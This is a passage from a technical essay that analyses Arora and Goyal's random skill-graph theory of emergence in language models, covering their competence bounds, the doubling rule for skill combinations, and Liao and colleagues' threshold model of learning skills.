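The last column shows that the theorem is not as strong as it could be. For any group containing 20 per cent of the skills, the number of a text's eight skills in the group follows a binomial distribution, so about 1.0 per cent of texts have five or more skills in it and another 4.6 per cent have exactly four. Because texts far outnumber skills, these percentages hold for every such group at once in almost every graph. An adversary who can fail 5 per cent of texts raises the group's failure share most by choosing the texts with the most skills in it. Those texts have an average of 4.2 skills in the group, which gives it an average failure share of 0.13. The theorem's bound corresponds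 to an average of 5.3 skills, and the bound from Markov's inequality corresponds to all eight.

The theorem's figure is higher because the proof bounds an average over all graphs. Almost every graph has no bad pairs, but a few extremely unlikely graphs contain so many that they raise the average. For single skills, summing the upper tail of the binomial distribution is simpler and more exact.

Arora and Goyal call a plot of all the valid combinations of α and β for a given θ and k a performance curve. Its horizontal axis shows the share of skills, 1 − α, and its vertical axis the largest failure share, βθ, so a lower curve is a better guarantee. Halving θ lowers the curve. Chen and Arora define the curve by setting the two sides of the condition equal, and they describe the result as a minimum guaranteed competence that a real model may exceed. For k = 8 and θ = 0.05, the calculated curve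 passes through these points:

| Share of skills covered | Counting alone | Theorem | Actual worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.085 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The claim that falling error brings competence at most skills needs little more than counting, and the random graph adds almost nothing for the better half of the skills. It makes a large difference near the bottom of the table. Counting alone would allow a model that fails on 5 per cent of texts to have no competence at all in 5 per cent of skills. Random mixing makes this impossible, for the same reason as in the earlier chemistry example, so the claim that even the weaker skills must improve depends on random mixing.

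The advantage over Markov's inequality disappears when errors become extremely rare. With k = 8 and α = 0.2, between two and three texts in a million need only skills from a given fifth of the skills. If the model fails on fewer texts than that, all the failures can be among them, and Markov's inequality is exact. But at that error rate it already guarantees that, for each of the stronger 80 per cent of skills, the model fails on fewer than two in 100,000 of the texts that need the skill.

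The guarantee was weak for the models of 2022. By the earlier estimates, Chinchilla could have failed on as many as 35 or 55 per cent of text pieces. When k is 8, the theorem guarantees a competence of only 0.11 on 80 per cent of skills at the 35 per cent failure rate, and no competence at 55 per cent. Lowering the limit on θ to 0.05 would take 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters and as many training tokens. Chinchilla may have been far more competent than the theorem guarantees.

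### Why more skills per text tighten the bound

If each text needed only one skill, an adversary could fail all the texts for a few chosen skills without affecting any other skill. When each text needs eight skills, a text that needs one of the chosen skills usually needs others from outside the group, so failing it also raises the failure share of those other skills. The more skills each text needs, the more the errors must spread out, and the closer the skills' failure shares must be to the average θ.

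Because k multiplies the relative entropy, the condition holds for a smaller β when k is larger. For θ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the largest failure share is 0.40 for k = 4, 0.31 for k = 8 and 0.24 for k = 16, compared with 0.50 from counting alone.

Arora and Goyal state in the caption of their plot that no valid α and β exist for k = 2 and θ = 0.1, but this is true only for α of about 0.2 or more. In the lemma behind their theorem, they state that suitable values exist for every k and θ. With k = 2 and θ = 0.1, H(θ)/θ is 4.69, so the relative entropy must exceed 2.345. For a given α, it can come arbitrarily close to log₂(1/α), its value at q = 1, which is enough whenever α is below about 0.197. With α = 0.15, the theorem limits the failure share to 0.64 for 85 per cent of skills, slightly better than the 0.67 that counting gives. With α = 0.1, the limit is 0.87, where counting gives 1.00. The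 theorem therefore applies when k = 2, but it adds very little.

### Does complex text teach skills better?

Arora and Goyal interpret k as a measure of a text's complexity. They expect a college text to need more skills than a primary school text. Since a larger k improves the guarantee at the same θ, they predict that more complex text will induce skills more effectively, provided the scaling laws stay the same. They say this generally matches experts' intuition, although they knew of no study of scaling laws for text of different quality.

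In a uniform cluster, the average failure share over skills is θ for any k, so raising k while θ stays the same cannot make a model more competent on average. It only rules out the most uneven distributions of errors, so the weakest skills can't fall as far behind the rest.

The condition that θ stays the same is also hard to meet, because a text that needs sixteen skills offers more opportunities for mistakes than one that needs eight. For k = 8, θ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the largest failure share is 0.31. If doubling k raised θ to only 0.13, the largest failure share would still be 0.31, so the doubling would bring no benefit. If failures of individual skills were rare and independent, and any one of them caused an error on the text, doubling k would nearly double θ.

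There is evidence that scaling laws depend on the text. In *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, Pandey (2024) generated training data from artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for building sentences at random, and varied the complexity of their syntax. The scaling laws changed with the complexity of the data, and how far the program gzip could compress the data was a good predictor of the change. When the data was harder to compress, the best use of a fixed compute budget shifted from more parameters towards more training data.

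*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds a measure of data quality to the Chinchilla formula. At the maximum quality of 1, the formula is unchanged, and lower quality increases the part of the loss that depends on the amount of training data. This is further reason to doubt that one law fits every corpus. But the paper defines quality as how little noise has corrupted the text, which is different from the number of skills a reader needs.

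In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025) made a more direct comparison. They had a language model rewrite 2 billion tokens of educational web pages with shorter sentences, more common words and simpler structures, while keeping the content much the same. They then trained models with 28 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on either the original texts or the simplified ones.

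After fine-tuning on seven language-understanding tasks, the models trained on the original text and those trained on the simplified text performed almost equally. The largest models averaged 71.2 with the original text and 70.8 with the simplified text, while at 124 million parameters the simplified text was ahead, 69.7 to 68.9. Without fine-tuning, the results were mixed. At 256 million parameters, training on the original text gave 42.1 per cent on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice reasoning test, against 38.8 per cent for the simplified text, but the simplified text gave better results at every size on a supplementary test of linguistic knowledge.

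Velasco and Roque also found that as the model shrank, its predictions worsened faster on the original text than on the simplified text. Complexity thus affected the relation between model size and loss, which Arora and Goyal's proviso excludes. The experiment is a weaker test of the prediction about skills, because the rewriting removed difficult words and sentence structures but may have left k, the number of skills each passage requires, almost unchanged. Someone reading a simplified passage about a sunset over Manila Bay still needs to know what a bay is and why people might sit on a bench to watch the sun go down.

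Velasco and Roque discuss an earlier comparison in which models trained on complex text, such as Wikipedia, did better than models trained on simpler text, such as children's books. Those sources also differ in topic and style, so the advantage may not have come from complexity. A proper test would vary the number of skills per text while keeping the skills, the subjects and the total amount of text the same.

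### Skills and texts of unequal frequency

Arora and Goyal extend the theorem to skills and texts of unequal frequency by replacing counts with probabilities. The failed texts have a total probability of θ, and the skills that fail on more than βθ of their texts, weighted by probability, have a total probability of at most α. The condition on α, β, θ and k stays the same.

The extension to skills with unequal frequencies replaces each skill with identical copies in proportion to its frequency, so a skill three times as common as another has three times as many copies. Drawing uniformly from the copies is then the same as drawing from the original distribution, and the earlier proof applies.

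The same trick fails for texts because copies of one text would all connect to the same k skills, so their edges would not be independent. Arora and Goyal instead sort the texts into classes of nearly equal probability and assume that each class contains far more texts than there are skills. They bound the probability of a bad pair within each class and multiply the bounds. Because the entropy function is concave, the product is largest when the weak skills are overrepresented among the failed texts to the same degree in every class, which gives the same condition as for the uniform cluster. No single text may have a probability close to θ, since an adversary could then use up the whole error allowance on that text.

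This proof has a gap. It counts the possible sets Y as if each took about the same share of texts from every class, but an adversary could choose mostly common texts or mostly rare ones. The conclusion still holds because, by the binomial calculation, the same proportion of texts in every class has four or five skills in a given group, so the adversary gains no advantage by concentrating the failures in one class.

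Because the theorem weights skills by frequency, its guarantee may cover only a minority of them. With α = 0.2, it covers skills that make up at least 80 per cent of all skill uses in the corpus. If 1,000 common skills out of 10,000 accounted for 80 per cent of uses, a model could satisfy the theorem and still fall below the guaranteed level on the 9,000 rarer skills.

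## Why should competence at combinations follow competence at single skills?

A language model that can resolve pronouns and do arithmetic may still fail on a text that needs both, so the claim about combinations needs its own argument. Arora and Goyal treat every combination of m skills as one "composite skill" and apply their theorem for single skills to these composite skills.

To apply the theorem to combinations of skills, Arora and Goyal prefer a construction that keeps the number of draws per text at k. The more obvious method is to treat a text that needs eight skills as one that needs four pairs. Because the eight skills are drawn independently, the four pairs are independent random pairs, and the theorem applies with k/m in place of k, where m is the number of skills in each combination. Each text then has four draws for pairs and only two for combinations of four. The theorem guarantees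 less when each text has fewer draws, so Arora and Goyal dismiss the resulting estimate as weak and often trivial.

### Joining texts together

The tensorization argument starts by dividing the test texts at random into groups of m and joining each group into one long text. Each long text keeps all the cloze questions from its parts and adds none. Each part needs k random skills, so the long text needs mk, which can be regrouped as k random combinations of m skills. For example, with k = 8 and m = 2, two joined texts need sixteen skills, or eight random pairs. The result is a new skill graph with combinations in place of skills, long texts in place of text pieces, and still k edges for each text.

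Joining text pieces into longer texts raises the error share. A long text counts as failed if any of its pieces fails, so if the model fails on a share θ of the pieces, it fails on at most mθ of the long texts made by joining m pieces. For θ = 0.05, that is at most 10 per cent of the joined pairs and 20 per cent of the joined fours. Random grouping sometimes puts two failures into the same long text, so the exact figures are lower, at 9.75 and 18.5 per cent.

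Arora and Goyal's lemma for combinations is the earlier theorem with mθ in place of θ. Suppose α and β satisfy

k × D(αβ‖α) > H(mθ)/(mθ)

Then, in almost every random graph, for all but a share α of the combinations, the model fails on at most a share βmθ of the long texts that need the combination. Setting m = 1 gives the theorem for single skills.

The proof for single skills requires far more texts than skills, so the proof for combinations requires far more long texts than combinations. With 10,000 skills there are 10^16 ordered combinations of four, more than any real collection of text could cover. Arora and Goyal meet the requirement by defining the test data as an arbitrarily large stream of text from the same source as the corpus. θ is then the model's error share on this imagined stream.

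### The doubling rule

Only the product mθ appears in the condition, so halving θ exactly offsets doubling m. Arora and Goyal state this as a corollary about loss. A model with an average loss of δ per text piece fails on at most a fraction 2δ of the pieces. A larger model with a loss of δ/m fails on at most 2δ/m of the pieces, and so on at most 2δ of the long texts made from m pieces. The larger model therefore has the same guarantee on combinations of m skills as the smaller model has on single skills.

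For k = 8 and α = 0.2, the table gives the largest failure share that the lemma allows for the stronger 80 per cent of combinations. A dash means the lemma gives no guarantee.

| Skills combined, m | θ = 0.20 | θ = 0.10 | θ = 0.05 | θ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.165 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.165 |
| 4 | – | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 8 | – | – | 0.98 | 0.56 |

At θ = 0.05, the guaranteed competence is about 0.84 for single skills, 0.69 for pairs, 0.44 for combinations of four and 0.02 for combinations of eight. Each column of the table has the same values as the one to its left, shifted down one row.

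Increasing both parameters and training tokens tenfold roughly halves the excess entropy, so Arora and Goyal conclude that each such increase doubles m, the number of skills a model can combine at a given level of competence. A model reasonably competent at single skills would be equally competent at pairs after one tenfold increase and at combinations of four after another. Chen and Arora call this the "Emergence Law".

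When some skills are more common than others, the lemma covers combinations that make up at least 1 − α of the total probability, but these may be a very small share of all combinations. In the earlier example, 1,000 common skills out of 10,000 account for 80 per cent of all uses. Combinations of four skills that include at least three common ones then have 82 per cent of the probability, although they make up only about 0.4 per cent of all combinations of four. A model could satisfy the guarantee for α = 0.2 by being competent at these alone.

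Arora and Goyal infer that combinations with more frequent skills will tend to emerge faster, which may well be true, but the theorem does not establish it. The failures could fall on common combinations as long as their total probability stayed within the limit.

### What a doubling costs

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) estimates that training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, each doubling of m, the number of skills combined, requires about a hundred times as much compute. Going from single skills to combinations of eight takes three doublings, and so about a million times as much compute.

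In Arora and Goyal's example, if a model is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens, a larger model trained on 10 trillion should be equally good at most combinations of eight skills. The general formula given with the example allows m tenfold increases in scale for combinations of m skills, but their corollary needs only log₂ m, which gives the three increases used here.

A developer who divides the compute budget well between parameters and data needs somewhat less compute. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits the Chinchilla results closely with a curve in which the excess loss is inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute, so halving the excess takes 2^6, or 64, times the compute. For the same data, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives exponents of 0.16 and 0.178, depending on the fitting method, which correspond to factors of about 76 and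 49. The exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 give a factor of 91.

Parameters and training data have to grow together. Quanta Magazine describes the rule as a doubling of the number of skills a model can combine for every tenfold increase in parameters or training data. The doubling requires halving the excess loss, and by the 2022 formula neither increase alone would do that. Chinchilla's excess loss of 0.25 would fall to 0.20 with ten times the parameters, or to 0.17 with ten times the data. Extra parameters alone could never halve it, because Chinchilla's limited training data accounts for 0.16 of it.

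### Using skills together or one after another

Suppose the joining procedure puts the councilmen sentence next to a passage about a glass falling onto a marble floor. The long text needs both pronoun resolution and a little physics, so it counts towards that pair of skills. But a model can answer the question about the councilmen and then the one about the glass without using the two skills together. Under Arora and Goyal's definition of competence, by contrast, a pair of skills counts only where a single text piece needs both.

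The lemma describes different kinds of competence depending on how the mk skills are regrouped, and Arora and Goyal do not specify the regrouping. One choice is to take one skill from each part of the long text. Random grouping makes the parts independent, so competence at the combination is the product of the competences at the single skills. A model with a competence of 0.95 at every skill would have 0.90 at pairs, 0.81 at fours and 0.66 at eights. These figures add no information about combining skills beyond what the single-skill figures already provide.

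On this reading, the doubling rule follows from the arithmetic of repeated trials. A typist who makes a mistake on 5 per cent of pages will make at least one mistake in 19 per cent of four-page letters. If she halves her error rate, she can type eight-page letters and make at least one mistake in only 18 per cent of them. She can type longer letters because she has become more reliable, not because she has learned to do anything new.

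The mathematics would also work for combinations of more skills than any text piece needs, although Arora and Goyal restrict m, the number of skills in a combination, to at most k, the number each text piece needs. If every text piece needed four skills and a model failed on 1.25 per cent of them, the lemma would guarantee a competence of about 0.60 on 80 per cent of combinations of eight skills, even though no text piece would need eight at once.

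The other choice is to take all m skills from the same part, which is possible when k is a multiple of m. Then the lemma does apply to skills used together. A long text fails whenever the part that needs the combination fails, so the combination's failure share in its own text pieces cannot exceed its failure share in the long texts. However, the failure share in the long texts also counts mistakes in the other m − 1 parts, which have nothing to do with the combination.

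### Average competence is the same for every m

For skills used together in one text, a simpler argument gives a stronger result. It does not appear in Arora and Goyal's paper, but it follows directly from their definition of competence, which fixes the m skills and draws the other k − m at random. Now suppose that the m skills are themselves a random draw from the same distribution. All k skills are then random, so the text is just an ordinary random text from the corpus. Averaged over random combinations, the error rate must therefore equal the overall error rate:

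average error rate on combinations of m skills = average error rate on text pieces, for every m from 1 to k

Counting pairs in the earlier graph of six text pieces gives the same result. Each text needs two skills and so contains one pair. The model that fails on texts 3 and 4 gets two of the six pairs wrong, so its average failure share is one third, the same as for single skills. With larger k, each text contains more combinations, but its success or failure still counts equally for all of them, so the average does not change.

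If a model fails on 5 per cent of text pieces, its average competence is 0.95 at single skills, pairs, combinations of four and, if k is at least eight, combinations of eight. It does not need to be scaled up tenfold to reach the same average for each larger combination.

This conflicts with the usual intuition, which Chen and Arora mention in their slides, that combinations of three skills are harder to learn than combinations of two. The conflict arises because, by the theory's definition, a text that tests one skill also requires k − 1 others, so it is as demanding as a text that tests eight. No task in the theory requires only pronoun resolution.

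Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested skills separately in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They followed nine open models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through training and noted when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. Models most often reached that accuracy on a composite task after reaching it on the component tasks.

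We would expect competence at combinations to follow competence at single skills if a composite answer is correct only when every step is. If two steps each succeed 70 per cent of the time, independently, both succeed only 49 per cent of the time. The finding therefore does not contradict the theory's equal averages, since the theory never compares a single component with a composite. But it does limit what those averages mean for someone who thinks of a single skill as something a model can practise by itself.

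### How much the assumptions already contain

The averaging argument assumes that text pieces draw their skills at random and that the model makes few mistakes on text pieces. Together, these premises contain most of the claim about combinations, because if ordinary texts are random combinations of k skills, a model that makes few mistakes on them already handles random combinations of k skills most of the time.

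The theory assumes that the skills each text needs are drawn at random, which makes the combinations in the test texts representative of all possible combinations. The conclusion can therefore extend to combinations of skills picked at random from a list. Without random draws, the counting would still hold for the combinations that people write about, weighted by how often they occur. But it would give no information about a combination such as chemical bonds and the rules of cricket if hardly any text needed both.

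A model with an average competence of 0.95 could still have no competence at many combinations, so random graph theory is still needed to limit how unevenly the failures can fall. The next table gives the largest failure share for the stronger 80 per cent of combinations when k = 8 and θ = 0.05. The column for the theorem within one text uses the estimate that Arora and Goyal dismiss, which treats eight skills as four pairs or two groups of four. Where that estimate doesn't improve on the figure from counting, the column repeats that figure.

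| Skills combined, m | Counting, one text | Theorem, one text | Theorem, joined texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.98 |

For pairs and larger combinations of skills, simple counting guarantees higher competence than the tensorization argument, which joins texts. For combinations of four, counting guarantees a competence of at least 0.75, while tensorization guarantees only 0.44. Arora and Goyal are right that their first estimate is often trivial, because from m = 4 on it adds nothing to counting.

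The table also shows that random mixing does less to keep failures from concentrating as combinations grow. A text that needs a weak single skill also needs seven others, so failures on such texts count against those skills too. When m equals k, each text contains exactly one combination, so failure on one combination need not affect any other. A model that fails on 5 per cent of texts could then fail on every text for one combination in twenty and on none for the rest. The theorem's distinctive contribution is therefore greatest for single skills and disappears when m equals k.

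### The case for a conservative bound

Arora and Goyal present the doubling rule as a provable lower bound and say that actual gains could be higher. One wrong answer makes a long text count as a failure, and, as with single text pieces, that failure counts against every combination in the text. They add that the theory may underestimate how fast skills emerge, because transformers, the networks behind current language models, may have mechanisms that the theory leaves out.

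This defence holds for skills used together if each combination comes from a single part. The joined-text figure is then a valid lower bound on competence, though a looser one than counting gives. The bound still depends on the Cloze Sufficiency Assumption and on questions that a model cannot answer without understanding the text, so "provable" applies only to the step from error share to competence, not to the whole chain from training to skill.

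The theorem also gives only a lower bound on growth, so it would still be true if a model's m grew fivefold after a tenfold scaling. Chen and Arora nevertheless say the theory's main prediction is that every tenfold scaling "will double the number of skills" a model can combine, and Arora summarised it as "K doubles" in his 2023 talk. An experiment that found doubling would fit the rule, but the theorem gives no reason to expect doubling rather than faster growth.

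*Skill-Mix* points out that the theory does not specify what it means to "combine" skills. The proof therefore cannot distinguish a model that uses two skills together from one that uses them one after another. The proof also covers only answering questions about existing texts, not writing new ones, although Quanta Magazine describes the rule in terms of generating text with two or four skills.

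### Slingshot generalization

Arora and Goyal use "slingshot generalization" to describe the wider effect in which a model trained on many skills at once becomes much better at each than one would expect from the amount of data for that skill. They introduce it with a simplified case in which each text needs only one skill. A corpus with D tokens and S equally common skills then consists of S small sub-languages with D/S tokens each.

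If the scaling law holds for the whole corpus, the part of the excess loss that depends on data is proportional to 1/D^0.28. At least half of the sub-languages have at most twice the average excess. A model of the same size trained on a single sub-language would have only D/S tokens, and its excess would be larger by a factor of S^0.28, which is about 13 for 10,000 skills.

Classical learning theory seems to rule this out when S is large. Its standard estimate for training on one sub-language gives an error of at least about 1/√(D/S), which is far above 1/D^0.28 once S is much greater than D^0.44 (about 25,000 for 10 billion tokens). But Arora and Goyal explain that this estimate assumes a learner without inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others. A model that shares its parameters across all the sub-languages can use what it learns from one to learn another,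 much as a person finds a sixth language easier to learn than a second.

The size of the gain depends on the assumption that the same scaling law, with the same constants, describes both the mixed corpus and each sub-language alone. If the sub-languages had nothing in common, mixing them would bring no such gain, because texts in one could not help with another. The factor of 13 would shrink if a single-skill corpus were easier to learn than ordinary text, because its data constant would be smaller. The thought experiment shows how much sharing the scaling law would imply under these conditions, but does not explain how a network achieves it.

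Arora and Goyal's main example of slingshot generalization is that competence at combinations emerges "essentially at the same scaling and same rate" as competence at single skills. This claim is stronger than their doubling rule, which requires a further tenfold scaling before pairs reach the level of single skills. The averaging argument supports the stronger claim, at least for averages. When the error share falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, average competence rises from 0.95 to 0.975 for combinations of every size up to k.

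## Does a smooth fall in loss produce a sudden jump in skill?

Arora and Goyal's theory does not predict sudden jumps in skill. A sudden jump would be a phase transition, an abrupt change that happens when some quantity passes a critical value, as when water freezes. Random graphs can have phase transitions, but the main theorem uses the graph only to limit how far errors can concentrate on a few skills. Arora and Goyal consider "slow emergence" the more accurate term, because performance on most tasks improves gradually as models and training sets grow. Tasks that resemble ordinary training text often improve soonest.

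They add that gradual improvement can look like a quick transition on a logarithmic scale. Suppose accuracy on some task grew by one percentage point for every billion parameters, reaching 100 per cent at 100 billion. Models with 0.1, 1 and 10 billion parameters would then score 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. A logarithmic axis spaces these four models evenly, so the curve stays close to the bottom for two thirds of its width and then rises steeply.

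### Where the guarantee starts

The theory contains a threshold in the error share θ. Arora and Goyal remark that their analysis applies only once θ drops below 1, and they connect this with tasks first showing improvement when the loss falls below some level. In practice the guarantee starts at a lower θ. With k = 8 and α = 0.2, the theorem gives no guarantee for the stronger 80 per cent of skills until θ falls to about 0.41. The guaranteed competence then rises continuously as θ falls further.

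This threshold is a property of the proof. Average competence in a uniform cluster is always 1 − θ, so a model that fails on half of all text pieces already has an average competence of 0.5, although the theorem guarantees nothing about such a model. As θ falls from 0.42 to 0.40, average competence rises from 0.58 to 0.60 without a jump.

The same caution applies to combinations of skills. Average competence is the same for combinations of every size up to k, so the model need not acquire small combinations before large ones. The guarantees do start in that order, because the lemma for combinations of m skills depends on mθ. Its guarantee starts when θ falls to about 0.41/m, which is 0.21 for pairs, 0.10 for combinations of four and 0.05 for combinations of eight. A plot of the guarantees would therefore show pairs, fours and eights rising from zero one after another, which could look like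 a series of new abilities.

Nayak and Varshney reach the same conclusion about the 2023 theory. They describe emergence in that theory as meaning that, as the model grows, so does the largest m with an error rate below a fixed target. This m rises in steps because it is a whole number, but the error rates change continuously, so there is no phase transition.

### How scoring can make a smooth curve steep

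Many tests give credit only if every part of an answer is correct. If a task has five steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^5. A model with p = 0.5 scores only 3 per cent and looks almost incapable of the task. The probability of completing it is 0.33 for p = 0.8, 0.59 for p = 0.9, and 0.77 for p = 0.95. Raising the reliability of each step by 15 percentage points, from 0.8 to 0.95, therefore adds about 45 points to the test score.

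This could explain much of the jump in three-digit addition, where accuracy rose from 1 to 8 to 80 per cent as models grew from 6 to 13 to 175 billion parameters. If each answer had three digits and the model got them right independently, its accuracy per digit would be the cube root of its score, or 22, 43 and 93 per cent. The score rises by about 6 points per doubling in size between the two smaller models and by about 19 points between the two larger ones. Accuracy per digit rises by about 19 points per doubling between the smaller models and 13 between the larger ones, so the apparent acceleration disappears. Independence is a crude assumption, because a mistake in carrying a one affects the next digit.

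Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo used this kind of reasoning against emergent abilities in general in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). According to Nayak and Varshney's summary, they argued that accuracy jumps because it is a coarse version of another measure that improves gradually. One such measure is token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one.

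Nayak and Varshney accept the argument about scoring but still expect real transitions. They think an underlying quantity, such as the ability to combine several skills, may itself have a threshold in model size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* offers some evidence for this. On certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell below a particular value, even when the researchers used continuous scores.

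The scoring argument therefore removes one reason to believe in sudden jumps, but it does not rule them out. Steep curves also still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum has little use for two correct digits out of three. Whether the underlying skill can jump depends on how models learn, which the 2023 theory does not address, since it takes the scaling law as given.

### Learning one new skill at a time

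Kuo-Yu Liao, Cheng-Shang Chang and Peter Hong added a learning process to the skill graph in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*. Their simplest learner starts with no skills and goes through a fixed set of training texts repeatedly. It can learn a skill from a text only if it has already learned all the other skills in that text. From then on, it recognises the skill wherever it occurs.

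The four texts below show how the process can spread and how it can stall.

| Text | Skills it needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | irony |
| 2 | irony, causality |
| 3 | arithmetic, pronouns |
| 4 | causality, arithmetic, pronouns |

On the first pass, the learner learns irony from text 1. That leaves only one new skill in text 2, causality, so the learner can learn that too. Texts 3 and 4 still have two new skills each, so the learner can't get any further.

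Engineers use a mathematically equivalent procedure to recover missing bits in messages. In a low-density parity-check code, the sender adds conditions such as "the sum of these bits is even". If exactly one of the bits in a condition is missing, the receiver can work it out from the others. Filling in that bit may leave another condition with only one missing. Liao and colleagues could therefore use density evolution, a method for calculating what share of the bits is still missing after each pass.

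The calculation uses c, the average number of skills in a text, and R, the number of training texts divided by the number of skills. Here c plays the role of k, and the number of skills in each text follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent chance events. A skill appears in cR texts on average. The calculation uses only one property of the Poisson distribution, that a count with average λ is zero with probability e^(−λ).

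Let q be the share of skills that the learner still does not know when progress stops. Now pick a skill and one of the texts that need it. The text has c other skills on average, of which cq are unknown. It can teach the chosen skill only if none of the others is unknown, which has probability e^(−cq). The probability p that it cannot teach the skill is therefore

p = 1 − exp(−cq)

A skill remains unknown only if none of its texts can teach it. On average, cR(1 − p) of them can, so

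q = exp(−cR(1 − p))

Putting the second equation into the first gives

p = 1 − exp(−c·exp(−cR(1 − p)))

The test error is also p. A fresh text contains cq unknown skills on average, and the learner understands the text only if it contains none, so the learner fails on a share 1 − exp(−cq) = p of fresh texts.

For some values of R, the equation has several solutions. The learner starts with no skills, so it stops at the solution with the highest error. The table gives the results for c = 4, calculated from the equations.

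| Texts per skill, R | Skills learned | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4% | 0.98 |
| 1.00 | 11% | 0.97 |
| 1.40 | 22% | 0.96 |
| 1.46 | 27% | 0.95 |
| 1.47 | 99.7% | 0.01 |
| 2.00 | 99.97% | 0.001 |

As R passes about 1.47, the error falls from 0.94 to 0.01. At the start, the learner can learn only from texts that need exactly one skill, which are about 7 per cent of the total. Below the threshold, the skills learned from these texts make too few other texts usable, and learning stops. Above it, each round of learning makes enough texts usable for the next round, until the learner knows nearly every skill.

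### What the jump depends on

The jump depends on c, the number of skills each text needs. For c = 3, the threshold is about one text per skill, and the error falls only from about 0.80 to 0.26. For c = 5, the threshold is about 2.5 texts per skill. When c is below e (about 2.72), the equation has no jump, because enough texts contain a single new skill for learning to proceed steadily.

More skills per text also make learning harder. Raising the average number of skills per text, c, from 3 to 5 multiplies the number of texts required by about 2.5. Arora and Goyal expect complex text to teach skills better, but only if the share of errors stays the same, which it does not in Liao and colleagues' model. With two texts per skill, a learner in that model does well when texts need three skills on average but fails on almost all of them when they need five.

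The threshold also depends on the learning rule. Liao and colleagues considered a learner that can acquire up to two new skills from the same text, which lowers the threshold from about 1.5 texts per skill to 0.5 for c = 4, and from about 2.5 to 0.6 for c = 5. Nobody knows which rule, if any, describes a language model, so these figures are not predictions of how much text a real model needs. Real models may also learn a skill partially, whereas this learner knows a skill either everywhere or not at all.

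### A jump in the error itself

In this model, the test error, which is the counterpart of Arora and Goyal's θ, drops sharply at the threshold along with the number of unknown skills. If errors on text pieces closely track excess entropy, as the Cloze Sufficiency Assumption requires, the training loss should drop sharply too. The model therefore explains how learning could be sudden, but not how skill could jump while loss follows the smooth curves that researchers measure.

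The curve beyond the threshold does not match those measurements either. Small errors are close to c·exp(−cR), so for c = 4, doubling the number of texts per skill from 1.47 to 2.94 would divide the error by nearly 400. In the Chinchilla formula, doubling the training data divides the data-dependent part of the excess loss by only about 1.2.

Total skill could still rise smoothly if different skills had different thresholds, because many small jumps would average out. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed something similar in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). Nayak and Varshney describe that paper as interpreting smooth power-law scaling as the average of emergence at different scales. But when Liao and colleagues divided skills into classes, they found that the thresholds tended to coincide. In their example, texts need an average of three skills from one class and seven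 from another, and the learner can acquire one new skill of each class from the same text. Both classes crossed their threshold at the same number of texts per skill.

The thresholds align because learning the skills in one class makes those in the other easier to learn. Once the learner knows most of the first class, many mixed texts contain only a few skills it has not learned, all from the second class. This could explain why several skills tend to emerge at about the same time, which Arora and Goyal list as a challenge for any theory. However, the trained models that Liu and colleagues followed learned different tasks at different stages. The alignment also makes the total error less smooth, because the jumps are no longer spread over a range of scales.

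Prerequisites can separate the thresholds again. In another version, a learner first acquires basic skills from general texts and then specialised skills from specialised texts. It cannot learn a specialised skill until it knows all the basic skills that skill depends on. When general and specialised texts need three skills each on average, and each specialised skill has three prerequisites on average, the learner needs more than about one text per skill at both stages. If it trains on too few general texts, adding specialised texts helps little, because it cannot use most of them.

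### Connected skills

Liao and colleagues also asked whether the skills that a learner acquires form a connected whole. They link two known skills if both occur in the same training text. A giant component is a connected group that contains a fixed share of all the skills, however many skills there are. They found that one exists when

c²Rζ > 1

where ζ is the share of skills the learner knows. The left-hand side is the average number of known skills that one can reach from a given skill in a single step. The skill occurs in cR texts, each with c other skills, and the learner knows a share ζ of them. If each skill leads to more than one other on average, the chains of links keep growing and join into one large group. If each leads to fewer than one, the chains soon end.

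Learning skills and connecting them can require different amounts of text. When texts need one skill on average, the test error falls gradually, but a giant component appears only at about 1.5 texts per skill because few texts link two skills. When texts need five skills on average, the learner acquires most skills at about 2.5 texts per skill and connects nearly all of them at the same point.

A giant component can also form before the jump. For c = 4, the condition is satisfied from about 0.81 texts per skill, while the error collapses at 1.47. At 1.4 texts per skill, the component would contain about a fifth of all skills, and it would grow to nearly all of them at the jump. Liao and colleagues give 1.1 texts per skill as the lowest ratio for any giant component, which is inconsistent with their formula. The calculation assumes that the learner acquires skills independently, and its results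 differed noticeably from simulations on random graphs when c was 1 or 2.

These simulations are the only experiments, and they did not involve trained language models. Liao and colleagues say it is unclear how a network trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters, learns a skill from a text. Their equations also include the number of texts but not the number of parameters. They suggest testing the theory by training small transformers on an artificial language with few skills, such as a simple programming language. Varying the number of texts per skill could then show whether the error drops suddenly.

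### Concepts, skills and the compute-optimal rule

Nayak and Varshney included model size in their theory and attributed the jump to something other than the loss. Their language model builds its skills from concepts, which it learns by the same process, one new item at a time. The number of concepts it can learn is proportional to its number of parameters, an idea they took from Michaud and colleagues. The number of texts is proportional to the number of training tokens.

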